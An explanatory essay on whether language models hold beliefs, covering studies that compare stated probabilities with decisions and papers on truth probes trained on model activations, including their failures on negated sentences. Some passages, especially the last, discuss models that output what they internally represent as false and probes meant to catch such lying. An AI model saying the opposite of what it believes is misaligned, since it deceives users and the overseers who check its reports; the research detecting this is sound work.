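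Noise of this size is realistic, since repeated answers to the same question had an average standard deviation of about 0.10 across all models and tasks. Random variation therefore probably explains part of the failures, and averaging several answers for each patient would reduce it. With fresh contexts, it is also unclear whether a model forms any probability at all when asked only for a decision.

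### Reasons compared with choices

Models can also give reasons for their choices. In *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making*, Freedman and Toni (2026) tested whether those reasons actually drive the choices. The models chose between two imaginary drugs, public policies or pieces of software. Each option was rated low, medium or high on four attributes, such as efficacy, adherence, safety and durability, and neither option was better on all four. The models also had to name the attribute that mattered most.

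Freedman and Toni used the choices in 400 problems per theme to estimate how much weight a model gave each attribute. If $D_f$ is the number of levels by which option A beats option B on attribute $f$, then

$$\ln\frac{P(A)}{1-P(A)}=\beta_0+\sum_f \beta_f D_f.$$

The product $\beta_f D_f$ is that attribute's contribution to the choice. Suppose efficacy has a weight of 1.2 and safety 0.8, drug A is one level better on efficacy, drug B is two levels better on safety, and they are otherwise equal. Efficacy then contributes 1.2 in favor of A and safety 1.6 in favor of B. If $\beta_0$ is zero, the formula predicts B because of safety, even though efficacy has the larger weight.

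On 100 new problems per theme, the formula predicted 80.4 percent of the choices made by four small models, each run with and without extended reasoning. Weighting all attributes equally would have predicted 69.2 percent. In only 61.0 percent of cases, the models named the attribute that the formula identified as driving the choice. This result is modest because a sensible reason has to favor the chosen option, so even guessing would be right more than a quarter of the time.

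The researchers also had the same models score, in a fresh context, how decisive each attribute was. The highest-scoring attribute matched the driver 61.3 percent of the time. These scores were more consistent across repetitions than the named reasons, but no closer to the pattern in the choices. Extended reasoning brought the named attribute closer to the driver on every theme for three of the four models, but the reasoning version of the fourth, Ministral 3, did worse on every theme.

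Some of the mismatches hardly matter, because the two attributes contribute almost equally. The models named something other than the attribute that contributed most 42 percent of the time in the quarter of cases where its lead was smallest, and 11 percent of the time in the quarter where its lead was largest. The models also weren't naming attributes at random. When Freedman and Toni replaced a drug's durability with the symmetry of its packaging or the thickness of the border on its label, the models named these in at most 0.3 percent of their answers.

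The formula could also be wrong about what drives a choice, so the researchers tested it on 314 cases in which the attribute it identified as the driver differed from the one the model named. Removing the formula's attribute from the prompt changed the model's choice 59.2 percent of the time, and removing the attribute the model named changed it 36.0 percent of the time. The formula was therefore often a better guide than the model's own explanation, although the attribute the model named still had some influence.

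Freedman and Toni call the pattern in the choices a weak form of "superficial belief", after the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel's view that belief consists in stable patterns of outward behavior. But the weights in their formula can reflect preferences as well as beliefs, so they aren't credences. A model may give safety a large weight because it believes that safer drugs lead to better outcomes for patients or because it has a stronger preference for avoiding harm. Choices between such options don't distinguish these explanations, whereas Yamin and colleagues can at least hold a stated probability fixed and see what the choices add.

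## Inferring one degree of belief from sixteen answers

If a model states a different probability each time it answers the same question, no single answer can be its degree of belief. In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Alex Smolin and Bryan Wilder suppose that a model has one hidden degree of belief about each case. Every answer reflects it imperfectly, as each answer on an exam reflects what a student knows. An observer can estimate the hidden number from some of the answers and use the estimate to predict the others. The better the predictions, the more useful it is to describe the model as having beliefs.

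### A hidden number

Call the hidden number $z$. It lies between 0 and 1 and belongs to a single case, for example one patient who may have kidney disease. When the model has to say yes or no to something, such as screening the patient, Smolin and Wilder assume that

$$\ln\frac{P(\text{yes}\mid z)}{P(\text{no}\mid z)}=\alpha+\beta\,\ln\frac{z}{1-z},\qquad \beta>0.$$

Each question has its own $\alpha$ and $\beta$. At one value of $z$, the model is as likely to say yes as no. If we call this value the threshold $\tau$, the formula becomes

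$$\frac{P(\text{yes}\mid z)}{P(\text{no}\mid z)}=\left(\frac{z/(1-z)}{\tau/(1-\tau)}\right)^{\beta}.$$

The larger $\beta$ is, the more sharply the model switches from no to yes at the threshold. With a threshold of 0.2 and a $\beta$ of 3, it answers yes 83 percent of the time if $z$ is 0.3 and 8 percent if $z$ is 0.1.

In the model, stated probabilities follow a Beta distribution, a standard choice for quantities between 0 and 1, with parameters $z\phi$ and $(1-z)\phi$. Their average is $z$, and a larger $\phi$ clusters them more closely around it. If $z$ is 0.3 and $\phi$ is 20, the standard deviation is 0.10. This part of the model fixes the scale of $z$. Without it, doubling the log odds in every case and halving every $\beta$ would fit the choices equally well.

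Once $z$ is fixed, the answers are independent, so any correlation between them must come from $z$. Suppose an observer thinks that $z$ is equally likely to be 0.1 or 0.3, and the model answers yes to the question above. She should now give 0.3 a probability of $0.83/(0.83+0.08)$, or about 0.91. Her probability of a yes to another question, with a threshold of one third and the same $\beta$, then rises from 20 to 35 percent. Smolin and Wilder do the same calculation for all values of $z$ between 0 and 1, using up to 15 answers at once.

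### Why the links need limits

A single number can describe any behavior if the links between the number and the answers are flexible enough. Suppose a model answers 13 yes-or-no questions about a patient. An observer could write 1 for each yes and 0 for each no, then put the digits after a decimal point to get a number such as 0.1011001110100. If each question's link reads off the matching digit, the number reproduces every answer, even if the model answered at random. *Real numbers, data science and chaos* (Boué, 2019) extends this trick to a smooth formula with one adjustable number, which can reproduce the outline of an animal or a recording of a man saying "Hello world". The number only stores the data, so the formula can't predict anything new.

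Wilder writes in his essay that "Raw predictability isn't enough". Testing whether the inferred degree of belief predicts unseen answers would expose a model that answers at random. But a flexible link between belief and answers would still fit a model that screened patients with a moderate chance of disease and ignored those most likely to be ill.

Smolin and Wilder therefore require $\beta$ to be positive, so that a higher $z$ always makes "yes" more likely. This requirement is a version of the monotonicity condition that Yamin and colleagues test, and the independence of the answers is a version of the sufficiency condition they test.

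Smolin and Wilder also tried two less restricted versions, and neither noticeably improved the predictions. One allowed the links to bend, as long as they kept rising. The other used two hidden numbers for each case, so the second could have captured, for instance, a reluctance to act on certain patients that had nothing to do with how likely they were to be ill.

### Three framings of one choice

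Each model answered sixteen questions about every case, and twelve of these came in matched sets of three. In one set, the model reads in one question that it should screen a patient if the probability of kidney disease is at least 33.3 percent, and in another that missing the disease is twice as bad as a false alarm. The third question is a bet that gains 2 points if the patient has the disease and loses 1 point otherwise.

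All three imply the same choice for someone who wants the best average result. If her credence in the disease is $z$, not screening costs her $2z$ on average and screening costs $1-z$, so she should screen when $z$ is above 1/3. The bet is worth $2z-(1-z)$ on average, which is positive under the same condition. In general, if a miss costs $r$ times as much as a false alarm, or the bet gains $r$ points, she should act when

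$$z>\frac{1}{r+1}.$$

Smolin and Wilder set $r$ to 2, 4, 9 and 19, which gives thresholds of 33.3, 20, 10 and 5 percent.

The other four questions asked for a numerical probability, a choice among five phrases from "very unlikely" to "very likely", a choice among five ranges of probability, and a decision with no threshold or payoffs. Every prompt told the model to reason before answering.

No threshold is above one third, so the experiment doesn't test whether a model holds back when it needs to be nearly certain. Models did badly at this in the experiments with penalties for wrong answers.

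### Kidneys, werewolves and surveys

The questions covered 500 cases in each of three domains. The kidney cases came from a US health survey. One profile describes a 70-year-old man without diabetes or high blood pressure, and gives details such as his weight relative to his height and his daily sodium intake. The model had to judge whether he had chronic kidney disease and whether to screen him.

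In the game Werewolf, players have secret roles. The werewolves try to eliminate everyone else, while the other players try to identify the werewolves and vote them out. Smolin and Wilder used transcripts of games between leading language models. They showed the model only what one of the innocent players could see and asked about a particular opponent. For the plain decision, the model had to imagine the last vote of the game and say whether it would eliminate that opponent.

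In the third domain, the model forecast the results of social science experiments. In one experiment, some participants read a news story about rising share prices and others read about a ranking of mobile phone networks. Both groups then rated whether blue-collar workers had become better or worse off over the past year. The model had to judge whether the first group's average rating was higher and which of the two conditions researchers should test again.

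The nine models ranged from Gemma 3 4B, which has 4 billion parameters, to GPT-5.6 Terra, which OpenAI released in 2026. The others were two larger versions of Gemma 3, Llama 3.1 70B, Qwen3 32B, DeepSeek V3.2, GLM-5 and GPT-5.6 Luna. For each model, Smolin and Wilder dropped every case in which any of the sixteen answers was in the wrong format. Most models lost very few cases, but Llama kept only 63 percent of its Werewolf cases, so its results there may look better than they should.

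### Predicting unseen answers

Smolin and Wilder fitted the links on most of the cases and kept a fifth for testing. In each test case, they estimated $z$ from the three questions about probability and used it to predict the 13 decisions. Then they did the reverse, estimating $z$ from the decisions and predicting the answers about probability.

They measured success mainly by concordance, which is the share of pairs, each with one patient the model chose to screen and one it didn't, in which the prediction was higher for the screened patient. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. The most capable models scored between 0.8 and 0.95, and the predictions accounted for 60 to 90 percent of the variation in their answers. Weaker models scored much lower. Their chance of saying yes rose only gradually with $z$, whereas the strongest models came close to switching from no to yes at a threshold.

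These predictions still relied on earlier examples of each question. To see whether $z$ could predict answers to unfamiliar ones, Smolin and Wilder used the same $\alpha$ and $\beta$ for all matched questions and let only the instructed threshold $\tau_j$ vary:

$$\ln\frac{P(\text{yes}\mid z)}{P(\text{no}\mid z)}=\alpha+\beta\left[\ln\frac{z}{1-z}-\ln\frac{\tau_j}{1-\tau_j}\right].$$

They fitted this formula on two framings and predicted choices in the third, for example using thresholds and error costs to predict bets. They did the same with domains, fitting on two and predicting the third, and then changed both the framing and the domain at once. For the most capable models, the predictions ranked the answers almost perfectly and accounted for roughly 60 to 80 percent of the variation. An observer who had never seen such a model bet or judge a game of Werewolf could still predict its bets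 on who the werewolf was. For weaker models, the predictions were considerably less accurate when the observer had no examples from the new setting.

A single stated probability was almost as informative as all the other answers together. Smolin and Wilder compared how far each raised concordance above the 0.5 that guessing would give. Suppose the stated probability alone gives a concordance of 0.88 and the full set of other answers gives 0.92. The stated probability then provides $0.38/0.42$, or about 90 percent, of the gain that the other answers provide. For the best models, the actual share was over 90 percent. An experimenter can therefore learn most of what such a model will do by asking one question. Weaker models' stated probabilities left out more, especially in the forecasts of social science experiments.

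### When the framing changes the threshold

A model can rank cases consistently and still not apply the threshold it was given. Smolin and Wilder used the fitted links to calculate the value of $z$ at which each model switched from no to yes, and compared it with the threshold in the prompt. GPT-5.6 Terra came close to the instructed thresholds in all three framings. Qwen3 32B was further off, and Gemma 3 4B further still. The weaker models' thresholds also varied between framings, and these models often needed a higher $z$ to accept a bet than to make the equivalent decision in another framing.

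A model might say that an event has a 60 percent chance and refuse a bet that gains 2 points if it happens and loses 1 if it doesn't. Taken alone, the refusal seems to contradict the stated probability. But if the model accepts the same bet whenever it states 70 percent or more, its choices still depend on how likely it finds the event, and its threshold for betting is just too high. Such a threshold could explain some of the bets that Pal and colleagues counted as contradicting a model's own probabilities.

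The stated probabilities could be at fault instead, since they set the scale of $z$. If a model always exaggerated them, its thresholds would appear too high, but by the same amount in every framing, so exaggeration can't explain why bets need a higher $z$ than the other framings do. Smolin and Wilder mention risk aversion as a possible reason, which would make the higher threshold a preference rather than an error. They suggest that weaker models have degrees of belief but don't necessarily hold them as probabilities that they can look up and compare with a threshold.

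### Branches of one line of reasoning

Each of the sixteen answers to a case followed its own separate reasoning, so $z$ describes what a model tends to think across many fresh contexts. In any one context, the model's reasoning may lead it to a different view. Smolin and Wilder tested this on Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2. For 30 cases in each domain, they had the model write five separate pieces of reasoning about how likely the event was. They then asked for a numerical probability five separate times after each piece, which gave 25 probabilities per case.

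Copies that shared the same reasoning gave more similar answers. The shared text typically explained about half of the variance in a model's answers to the same case. If those answers have a standard deviation of 0.10, for instance, differences between the pieces of reasoning account for a standard deviation of about 0.07, and so does the variation among copies of the same piece. (Variances add up, but standard deviations don't.)

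In a second version, they used 20 pieces of reasoning per case and asked all sixteen questions after each one. They then predicted some of the answers from others that followed either the same piece or a different piece about the same case. Answers that followed a different piece were usually still predictive, so separate instances of a model had similar opinions. Answers that followed the same piece were generally more predictive, sometimes by a wide margin.

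It is less clear that the reasoning changes a belief. All the copies read the same text before answering, and it would probably sway a human reader too. The prompt for the reasoning didn't require a number, but it did ask how likely the event was, so the model could have written "about 20 percent" and the copies could have repeated it.

### Belief as a pattern in behavior

Whether these predictions are evidence of belief depends on what a belief is. According to interpretationism, a system has beliefs and desires if we can predict its behavior well by assuming that it has them and acts rationally on them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief* (2006) names Davidson and Daniel Dennett as the best-known defenders of this view, and describes Dennett's version through three ways of predicting what people do. Physics is enough to predict a diver's path through the air. Knowing what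 hearts are for helps us predict that a jogger's pulse will rise on a hill. The practical way to predict that a woman will board up her windows is to assume that she believes a hurricane may be coming and wants to protect her house. For Dennett, to have beliefs is to behave in patterns that this last method captures and the other two would miss.

Smolin and Wilder apply the idea to one kind of decision and quantify it. In their experiment, $z$ serves as the belief, the payoffs in the prompt serve as the desire, and the link allows for imperfect rationality. The most capable models do well by this standard.

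In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein (2026) suggest that instability may be the most serious threat to the idea that models have beliefs and desires. If a slight change of wording can make a model behave very differently, it is hard to see the model as pursuing a goal based on a settled view. They call for tests of models' stability, and the matched framings provide one. The strongest models largely passed it, at least for short decisions with two options.

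Another of their unresolved doubts is that interpretationists attribute beliefs and desires together, yet language models mostly get their goals from the prompt. Twelve of the 13 decisions in the experiment came with a rule or payoffs, so they are little evidence of what a model would pursue without instructions. This doubt weakens the case that models are agents in Dennett's full sense. I think it is a weaker objection to measuring their beliefs, because an accountant who carries out a client's wishes still acts on her own view of the facts.

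The test also leaves out part of Dennett's standard. As Wilder describes it, a system has beliefs if we can predict it by assuming that it believes roughly what it ought to, given its information and purposes. Smolin and Wilder's predictions don't depend on whether $z$ is a sensible response to the evidence. A model that suspected Werewolf players in alphabetical order, and acted consistently on those suspicions, would get excellent scores. The best models can now forecast about as well as prediction markets, which is some evidence that they form sensible beliefs from their information.

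### What a skeptic can still deny

A much simpler program could pass the basic test too. A calculator could turn a patient's age, weight and blood pressure into a probability of kidney disease, and recommend screening above whatever threshold the user enters. One number would predict all its answers, but few people would say that it believes anything about the patient. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) explains that thermometers raise the same problem for interpretationism. Dennett answers that we should attribute beliefs to a system only where this explains it better than treating it as a physical object or an artifact. The calculator's formula explains it completely, but nobody has such a formula for a large language model. The language model can also go on to judge a game of Werewolf, which the calculator couldn't do.

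A skeptic could still explain the pattern in the language model's answers as an artifact. Developers train the model to estimate probabilities and follow instructions, and every prompt in the experiment gives it room to reason before answering. It might write down an estimate, compare it with the threshold and answer accordingly. That would produce the same pattern even if the model had no opinion about the patient until it needed one to answer. An interpretationist can reply that an estimate that guides so many different choices is a belief, even if it lasts only briefly.

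We might also mistake a useful summary for a real thing. The Ideas Letter's *Reify This* describes how the psychologist Charles Spearman used correlations between mental measurements to look for a single hidden variable, intelligence. The biologist Stephen Jay Gould called this reification. Similarly, the success of $z$ doesn't prove that the network contains a corresponding quantity. Some interpretationists wouldn't see this as a problem. On one such view, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, beliefs are like the equator, which isn't painted on the ground but still lets us say true things about where countries are.

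Other philosophers think that behavior can never settle the matter. In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), Block argues that two systems could behave identically in every possible situation and still differ in whether their behavior is intelligent, because they process information differently. His example is a machine that answers questions as an intelligent person would but has no intelligence. A reply, *Behaviorism and psychologism*, attributes the machine's failing to its use of language rather than its internal processes.

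Smolin and Wilder concede that a skeptic could accept all their predictions and still deny that language models have beliefs. Representationalists, for example, hold that believing something means having an internal state that represents it and plays the right part in reasoning and action. For them, $z$ at most describes what such a state would have to do, and researchers would still have to find that state among the model's activations.

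## Truth probes and the problem of negation

Researchers train probes to predict from a model's activations whether a sentence is true. A probe that worked on any sentence could show what a model represents as true even when the model writes something else. Early probes did well on simple sentences but failed when the word "not" was added.

### How a probe is trained

A researcher collects sentences that she has labelled true or false and gives them to the model one at a time. For each sentence, she records the vector at the last token in one layer. Only that token's vector can draw on the whole sentence. The simplest probe multiplies each number in the vector by a weight, adds up the results and turns the sum into a probability:

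$$p(\text{true})=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(w\cdot h+b)}}.$$

Here $h$ is the model's vector, $w$ is the list of weights and $b$ is a constant. Training adjusts $w$ and $b$, but not the language model, until the probability is close to 1 for true sentences and close to 0 for false ones. The weights define a direction in the space of activations, often called a truth direction. The further a sentence's vector lies along this direction, the higher the probe's probability that the sentence is true.

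A vector can contain thousands of numbers, so a probe can separate a few hundred true and false sentences by accident. The researcher therefore has to test the probe on new sentences, preferably about a different subject.

Azaria and Mitchell ran such a test in *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying* (2023). They reasoned that a model needs some record of whether a sentence is true in order to predict what follows it. After "The sun orbits the Earth", for instance, the next sentence may well be "This is an old misconception". They collected 6,084 sentences on six topics, mostly from tables. For example, they made a false version of "The atomic number of Hydrogen is 1" by replacing the number with one from another row. They trained a small neural network on the activations for five topics and tested it on the sixth.

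The classifier averaged 71 percent accuracy on the best of five layers of Facebook's OPT-6.7b, ranging from 61 percent for animals to 81 percent for cities. On a Llama 2 model, it averaged 83 percent. Asking OPT directly did little better than guessing, even with a few solved examples in the prompt. The same kind of classifier reached only 54 percent on the activations of BERT, an older and smaller model. So the classifier seemed to detect something that OPT had learned about the world but that its answers didn't reflect.

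### Probes without labels

Labels limit a probe's training to questions that people can already answer. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, had tried to do without them by using coherence instead. They wrote out each yes-or-no question twice, once with the answer "Yes" and once with "No", so that exactly one version was true. Their probe gives the two versions probabilities $p^+$ and $p^-$, and training minimizes the average of

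$$\left[p^+-(1-p^-)\right]^2+\min(p^+,p^-)^2.$$

The first term is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1, as the probability axioms require for a claim and its negation. The second term penalizes hedging, because otherwise a probe could make the first term zero by giving 0.5 to everything.

*Still No Lie Detector for Language Models* (Levinstein and Herrmann, 2023) points out that the probe's outputs aren't credences even if the method works, because the loss penalizes hedging. Probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4 for a statement and its negation have a loss of 0.16, while 0.99 and 0.01 have a loss of 0.0001. Training therefore pushes the probe toward certainty however unsure the model is, so at best the method finds what the model believes outright.

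Before training, Burns and colleagues subtracted the average "Yes" vector from every "Yes" vector, and did the same for "No", to keep the probe from learning which word came last. Swapping the two probabilities leaves the loss unchanged, so training doesn't determine which of the probe's outputs means "true". To score the probe, they tried both interpretations and kept the more accurate one, so its measured accuracy could never fall below 50 percent.

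The probe's accuracy averaged 71.2 percent across five models, compared with 67.2 percent for the models' own answers and 83.7 percent for a probe trained with labels. On GPT-J, the only model in the study built like today's chatbots, its accuracy was about 62 percent. The most encouraging result came from prompts that began with wrongly answered questions. These prompts reduced the accuracy of one model's own answers from 80.4 to 70.9 percent, but the probe's accuracy rose slightly, from 82.1 to 83.8 percent. The model seemed to still represent the right answers internally while its output imitated the wrong ones.

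However, properties other than truth also satisfy the loss function. The table compares two imaginary probes on four questions. One tracks the truth, and the other outputs "yes" if the question is about animals and "no" otherwise.

| Question | Right answer | Truth probe: $p^+$, $p^-$ | Animal probe: $p^+$, $p^-$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Are cats mammals? | Yes | 1, 0 | 1, 0 |
| Are sharks mammals? | No | 0, 1 | 1, 0 |
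| Is Rome in Italy? | Yes | 1, 0 | 0, 1 |
| Is Rome in Spain? | No | 0, 1 | 0, 1 |

In every row, each probe's two probabilities add up to 1 and one of them is zero. Both probes therefore have zero loss, even though the animal probe gets half the answers wrong.

### Adding the word "not"

Levinstein and Herrmann tested both methods on LLaMA 30b, a larger model, using its last layer and the fourth and eighth from the end. They first repeated Azaria and Mitchell's experiment. Probes trained on other topics correctly classified 81 to 83 percent of the sentences about scientific facts, depending on the layer.

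They then tested the probes on negated facts, such as "The earth doesn't orbit the sun". Accuracy fell to between 37 and 41 percent, which is worse than chance. They trained new probes on all the original topics, including the plain versions of the facts, and on 550 negated sentences about companies. These probes reached only 53 to 60 percent on the negated facts. Anyone who knows that the earth orbits the sun and understands the word "not" can tell that the negated sentence is false. The probes must have learned something that correlates with truth in plain sentences but not in negated ones.

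The method without labels did no better. On pairs made of a sentence and its negation, the probes achieved a very low loss but an accuracy of only 50 to 57 percent. In two of the three layers, they had mostly learned to detect which sentence contained a negation. The average probability they assigned was at least 0.97 for plain sentences and at most 0.04 for negated ones, whether or not the sentences were true. Subtracting the averages should have hidden this difference, but the probes, which were small neural networks, still detected it.

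### Properties that coincide with truth

Levinstein and Herrmann compare the fault to a well-known problem in image recognition. If every cow in the training pictures stands on grass and every camel on sand, a classifier may learn to recognize the ground, and then it will call a cow on a beach a camel. They accept that more negated sentences in the training data would probably produce better probes, but they expect other properties to cause the same trouble.

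Their reason is that a researcher can train and test a probe only on sentences she can label with confidence. Nearly all such sentences, if true, are also widely believed, easy to verify online and accepted by scientists. A probe that detected any of these properties would score almost as well as one that detected truth. She could separate some of these properties from truth, for example by including popular misconceptions, but hardly expert acceptance, since she relies on experts for her labels. She also can't use sentences she doesn't know how to label, such as "France is hexagonal" or a claim about how a higher minimum wage would affect employment, even though a probe would be most useful for uncertain claims.

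Requiring a probe to be coherent doesn't ensure that it tracks truth. On a clear question, most people accept either the claim or its negation, so a probe for popular opinion would also give one of them 1 and the other 0. Levinstein and Herrmann add that enforcing all the probability axioms would rule out some properties but would still leave many besides truth.

Even a probe that always distinguished true statements from false ones might not measure the model's beliefs. In one thought experiment, a forecaster relies entirely on her uncle's stock tips, which are always wrong. She makes excellent forecasts by reversing every tip, but her uncle doesn't believe those forecasts or invest according to them. Similarly, a probe is trained to turn a model's information into right answers, whether or not the model draws those conclusions itself. The criteria that Herrmann and Levinstein proposed in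 2024 therefore require the model to use what the probe finds.

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) reached a similar conclusion about the method without labels in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*. They proved that for any yes-or-no feature of the questions, such as being about animals, some probe classifies the questions by that feature and has the lowest possible loss. The proof doesn't show that training will find such a probe, because that depends on what stands out in the activations, so they also ran experiments to see what training finds.

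One experiment used prompts that asked whether a movie review was positive or negative, and added either "Banana" or "Shed", chosen at random, to the end of each prompt. The probing method usually identified sentiment well without these words, but with them its accuracy fell to 50 percent, and many of the probes perfectly separated "Banana" prompts from "Shed" prompts. Two simpler methods that look for the main pattern in the activations also detected the random words.

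In a more realistic version, the prompt said whether someone named Alice thought the review was positive. The probes reported Alice's opinion instead of the review's sentiment. When the prompt described only her general outlook, almost half the probes still learned her opinion on one group of texts.

The experiment with Alice's stated opinions is slightly unfair because the prompt said that everyone always copies her answers. This made her verdict a likely next word, so the probe may have found an accurate forecast of the text. The activations still distinguished positive from negative reviews, though less prominently. But someone who didn't already know the right answers couldn't have told which of the two patterns was the model's own view. In a post about their results, Farquhar and colleagues gave a 70 percent probability that methods of this general kind, which rely on consistency without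 labels, won't be directly helpful.

### Why "not" can reverse a probe

Later work has explained much of the failure on negated sentences. In *The Geometry of Truth*, Marks and Tegmark (2023) studied Llama 2 models of different sizes using simple, unambiguous sentences. These included sentences of the form "The city of [city] is in [country]", translations of Spanish words, comparisons of numbers, and versions of the first two with "not".

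To find where a model might represent whether a sentence is true, researchers gave it the false sentence "The city of Chicago is in Canada" and asked whether it was true. They then replaced the model's activations, one at a time, with those from the true sentence "The city of Toronto is in Canada". If a replacement made the model more likely to answer "TRUE", the activation at that point affected its answer. This happened at the city's name, at the point where the model gives its answer, and at the end of the sentence, where the model could have stored a judgment about the whole sentence.

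They obtained a direction by subtracting the average vector of the false sentences from the average vector of the true ones. Changing a model's activations along such directions made it treat false statements as true and true statements as false, so the directions had some influence on its answers.

In the early layers of the 13-billion-parameter model, the directions for plain and negated sentences were opposite. A few layers later they were perpendicular, and later still they lined up. Marks and Tegmark suggest that a model may represent something like close association as well as truth. For example, "The city of Paris is in France" is true and "The city of Paris is not in France" is false, but both mention a closely associated city and country.

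A little algebra shows how two such features could produce all three patterns. Suppose a layer represents truth with strength $s$ and association with strength $a$, in perpendicular directions. A true plain sentence then has the coordinates $(s,a)$ and a false one $(-s,-a)$. "The city of Paris is not in Australia" is true but combines two places that have little to do with each other, so a true negated sentence has the coordinates $(s,-a)$ and a false one $(-s,a)$. Subtracting the false average from the true one gives $(2s,2a)$ for plain sentences and $(2s,-2a)$ for negated ones. We can compare the two directions by multiplying their matching coordinates and adding the results:

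$$(2s)(2s)+(2a)(-2a)=4(s^2-a^2).$$

If the layer represents association more strongly than truth, the result is negative, and a probe trained on plain sentences misclassifies every negated sentence. If it represents both equally strongly, the directions are perpendicular, and the probe does no better than chance on negated sentences. If it represents truth more strongly, the probe classifies both kinds correctly. Training on plain and negated sentences together cancels the association and leaves $(2s,0)$, which is the truth direction.

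Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler proposed a similar separation into two directions in 2024, as Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) explain in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*. One direction distinguishes true sentences from false ones whether or not they contain a negation. The other depends on polarity, meaning whether a sentence affirms or denies something. It classifies affirmative sentences correctly but reverses the labels on their negations, as association does in the algebra above.

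Bürger and co-authors examined a single layer, whereas Poulis and colleagues trained probes in all 32 layers of Llama 3.1 8B. Poulis and colleagues measured concordance, the share of pairs of one true and one false sentence in which the probe scored the true one higher. From layer 4 on, probes trained on plain sentences about cities were almost perfect on new sentences of the same kind. But from layer 4 to layer 10, their concordance on negated sentences was close to 0, which means they scored the false sentence higher in nearly every pair. In the middle layers, probes trained the same way handled negated sentences well.

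Their measurements of the two directions fit this pattern. In layer 7, the direction that depends on polarity explained about 38 percent of the variation related to truth, and the general direction about 10 percent. In layer 12, the layer Bürger and co-authors had studied, each explained about 33 percent. In later layers, the general direction explained more. These results suggest that the model first represents whether the parts of a sentence belong together and only later accounts for how "not" changes the claim.

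This doesn't fully explain Levinstein and Herrmann's results, because they used late layers, where a probe should handle negation if this account is right. They also used an older model, less tidy sentences and a more flexible classifier than a single direction, any of which might explain the difference. Still, high accuracy on sentences without negation is weak evidence that a probe has found truth, since a probe in layer 7 could classify almost all of them correctly and almost all of their negations incorrectly.

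### Truth or wording

A probe could also succeed because a sentence's wording correlates with whether the sentence is true. In *How High Is 0.6?*, Garg (2026) checked this for Marks and Tegmark's probes by training simple classifiers that used only which words and short strings of letters a sentence contained, with no language model to supply knowledge about the world.

When the training and test sentences came from the same set, wording alone was enough to classify 99 percent of the "larger than" sentences and 97 percent of the "smaller than" ones correctly. For example, a sentence that starts with "ninety-five is larger than" is usually true, so its truth can be guessed without reading the rest. A probe's success within either of these sets therefore shows very little. For sentences about cities, judging by wording did no better than chance.

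Testing a probe on a different set of statements from the one it was trained on is more informative, because patterns in the wording of statements about numbers don't help with statements about Spanish. The table gives the accuracy of the wording-only classifiers and of the original probes on two sizes of Llama 2.

| Trained on | Tested on | Wording alone | Probe, 13B | Probe, 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
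| "Larger than" and "smaller than" | Spanish translations | 49% | 97% | 97% |
| Cities, plain and negated | Negated translations | 50% | 96% | 99% |
| Cities, plain only | Cities, negated | 35% | 75% | 37% |
| "Larger than" only | "Smaller than" | 0% | 7% | 55% |

In the first two rows, the probes do far better than wording alone. The second row is also good evidence that association doesn't explain their accuracy. The probes were trained on plain and negated city sentences together, where association doesn't predict truth, so relying on it would not have helped in training. A probe that relied on it anyway would be wrong on nearly every negated translation. The probes were right at least 96 percent of the time, so they detect something that carries over from geography to vocabulary and takes "not" into account.

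In the last two rows, the training data contained only one kind of sentence. A classifier trained on "larger than" sentences can learn that a big number at the start means the sentence is true, which is the opposite of the rule for "smaller than" sentences. The probe on the 13B model made nearly this mistake, and on the 70B model it was close to guessing. A probe trained on plain city sentences got 75 percent of the negated ones right on the 13B model but only 37 percent on the 70B model. This may be because the layer that the probe read in the 70B model represented association more strongly than truth.

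A researcher who anticipates a reversal can therefore prevent it by including both kinds of sentence in the training data. But Levinstein and Herrmann's worry applies to properties she hasn't thought of or can't separate from truth.

### Where transfer still fails

Poulis and colleagues found that truth directions generalize less well when a model has to work something out, as in "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in Germany: Athens, Paris, Munich, Beijing, Dortmund." A probe trained on lists of two cities had a concordance of only 0.57 on lists of five, where 0.5 is chance. A probe trained on lists of five reached 0.82 on new lists. The activations therefore contained information about whether the longer statements were true, but the first probe's direction captured little of it.

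Probes trained on sums with one operation, such as 37 + 15 = 52, also became much less reliable on sums with two or three. Some of these failures may have occurred because the model had no belief for the probe to find. Poulis and colleagues didn't check whether the models could answer the questions, and a small model may not finish a three-step calculation while it reads the sentence.

The best direction for a truth probe also depends on the prompt. When "Is the following correct?" came before simple facts, the best direction was nearly perpendicular to the one found without the question, even though the question didn't change whether the facts were true or, presumably, what the model knew. The question also made some probes more general. Without it, probes trained on sums with two operations transferred only weakly to facts about cities, but adding it raised their average concordance to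 0.96. The models may evaluate a sentence more thoroughly when asked whether it is correct.

Different kinds of questions may also involve different directions. Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues (2026), in *Correctness Is a Direction*, took the average difference between right and wrong answers to 50 science questions and used this direction to choose among answers to new questions. This improved accuracy on related school and university subjects by 6 to 20 percentage points over choosing the answer with the highest token probability. But it failed on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that some people answer wrongly because of popular misconceptions.

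A direction trained on TruthfulQA itself picked the right answer 72 to 81 percent of the time, compared with 29 to 40 percent for token probabilities. So the models contained information that distinguishes truth from popular error, but the direction learned from science questions didn't capture it. This may be because the science direction partly represented how familiar or widely accepted an answer is.

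Armstrong and colleagues attribute the failure to geometry, because the directions for different tasks were nearly perpendicular in two of the three models they compared. This may not be the whole explanation, since the directions for science questions and school biology were also nearly perpendicular in those two models, even though transfer between science questions and school subjects generally worked.

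Probes also need a way to handle sentences about which a model has no belief. A classifier with only the labels "true" and "false" will assign one of them even to a sentence that places an invented town in an invented country. *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad, 2025) proposes using more than two categories.

The hardest test for a probe is a model that has learned to say the opposite of what it believes. Cooney (2026) trained 13 such models in *Did you lie?*. He used the reasoning they wrote before answering as evidence of their beliefs, and checked that these beliefs carried over to new tasks. He compared two probes with a classifier based on token probabilities and with a language model that read the written reasoning.

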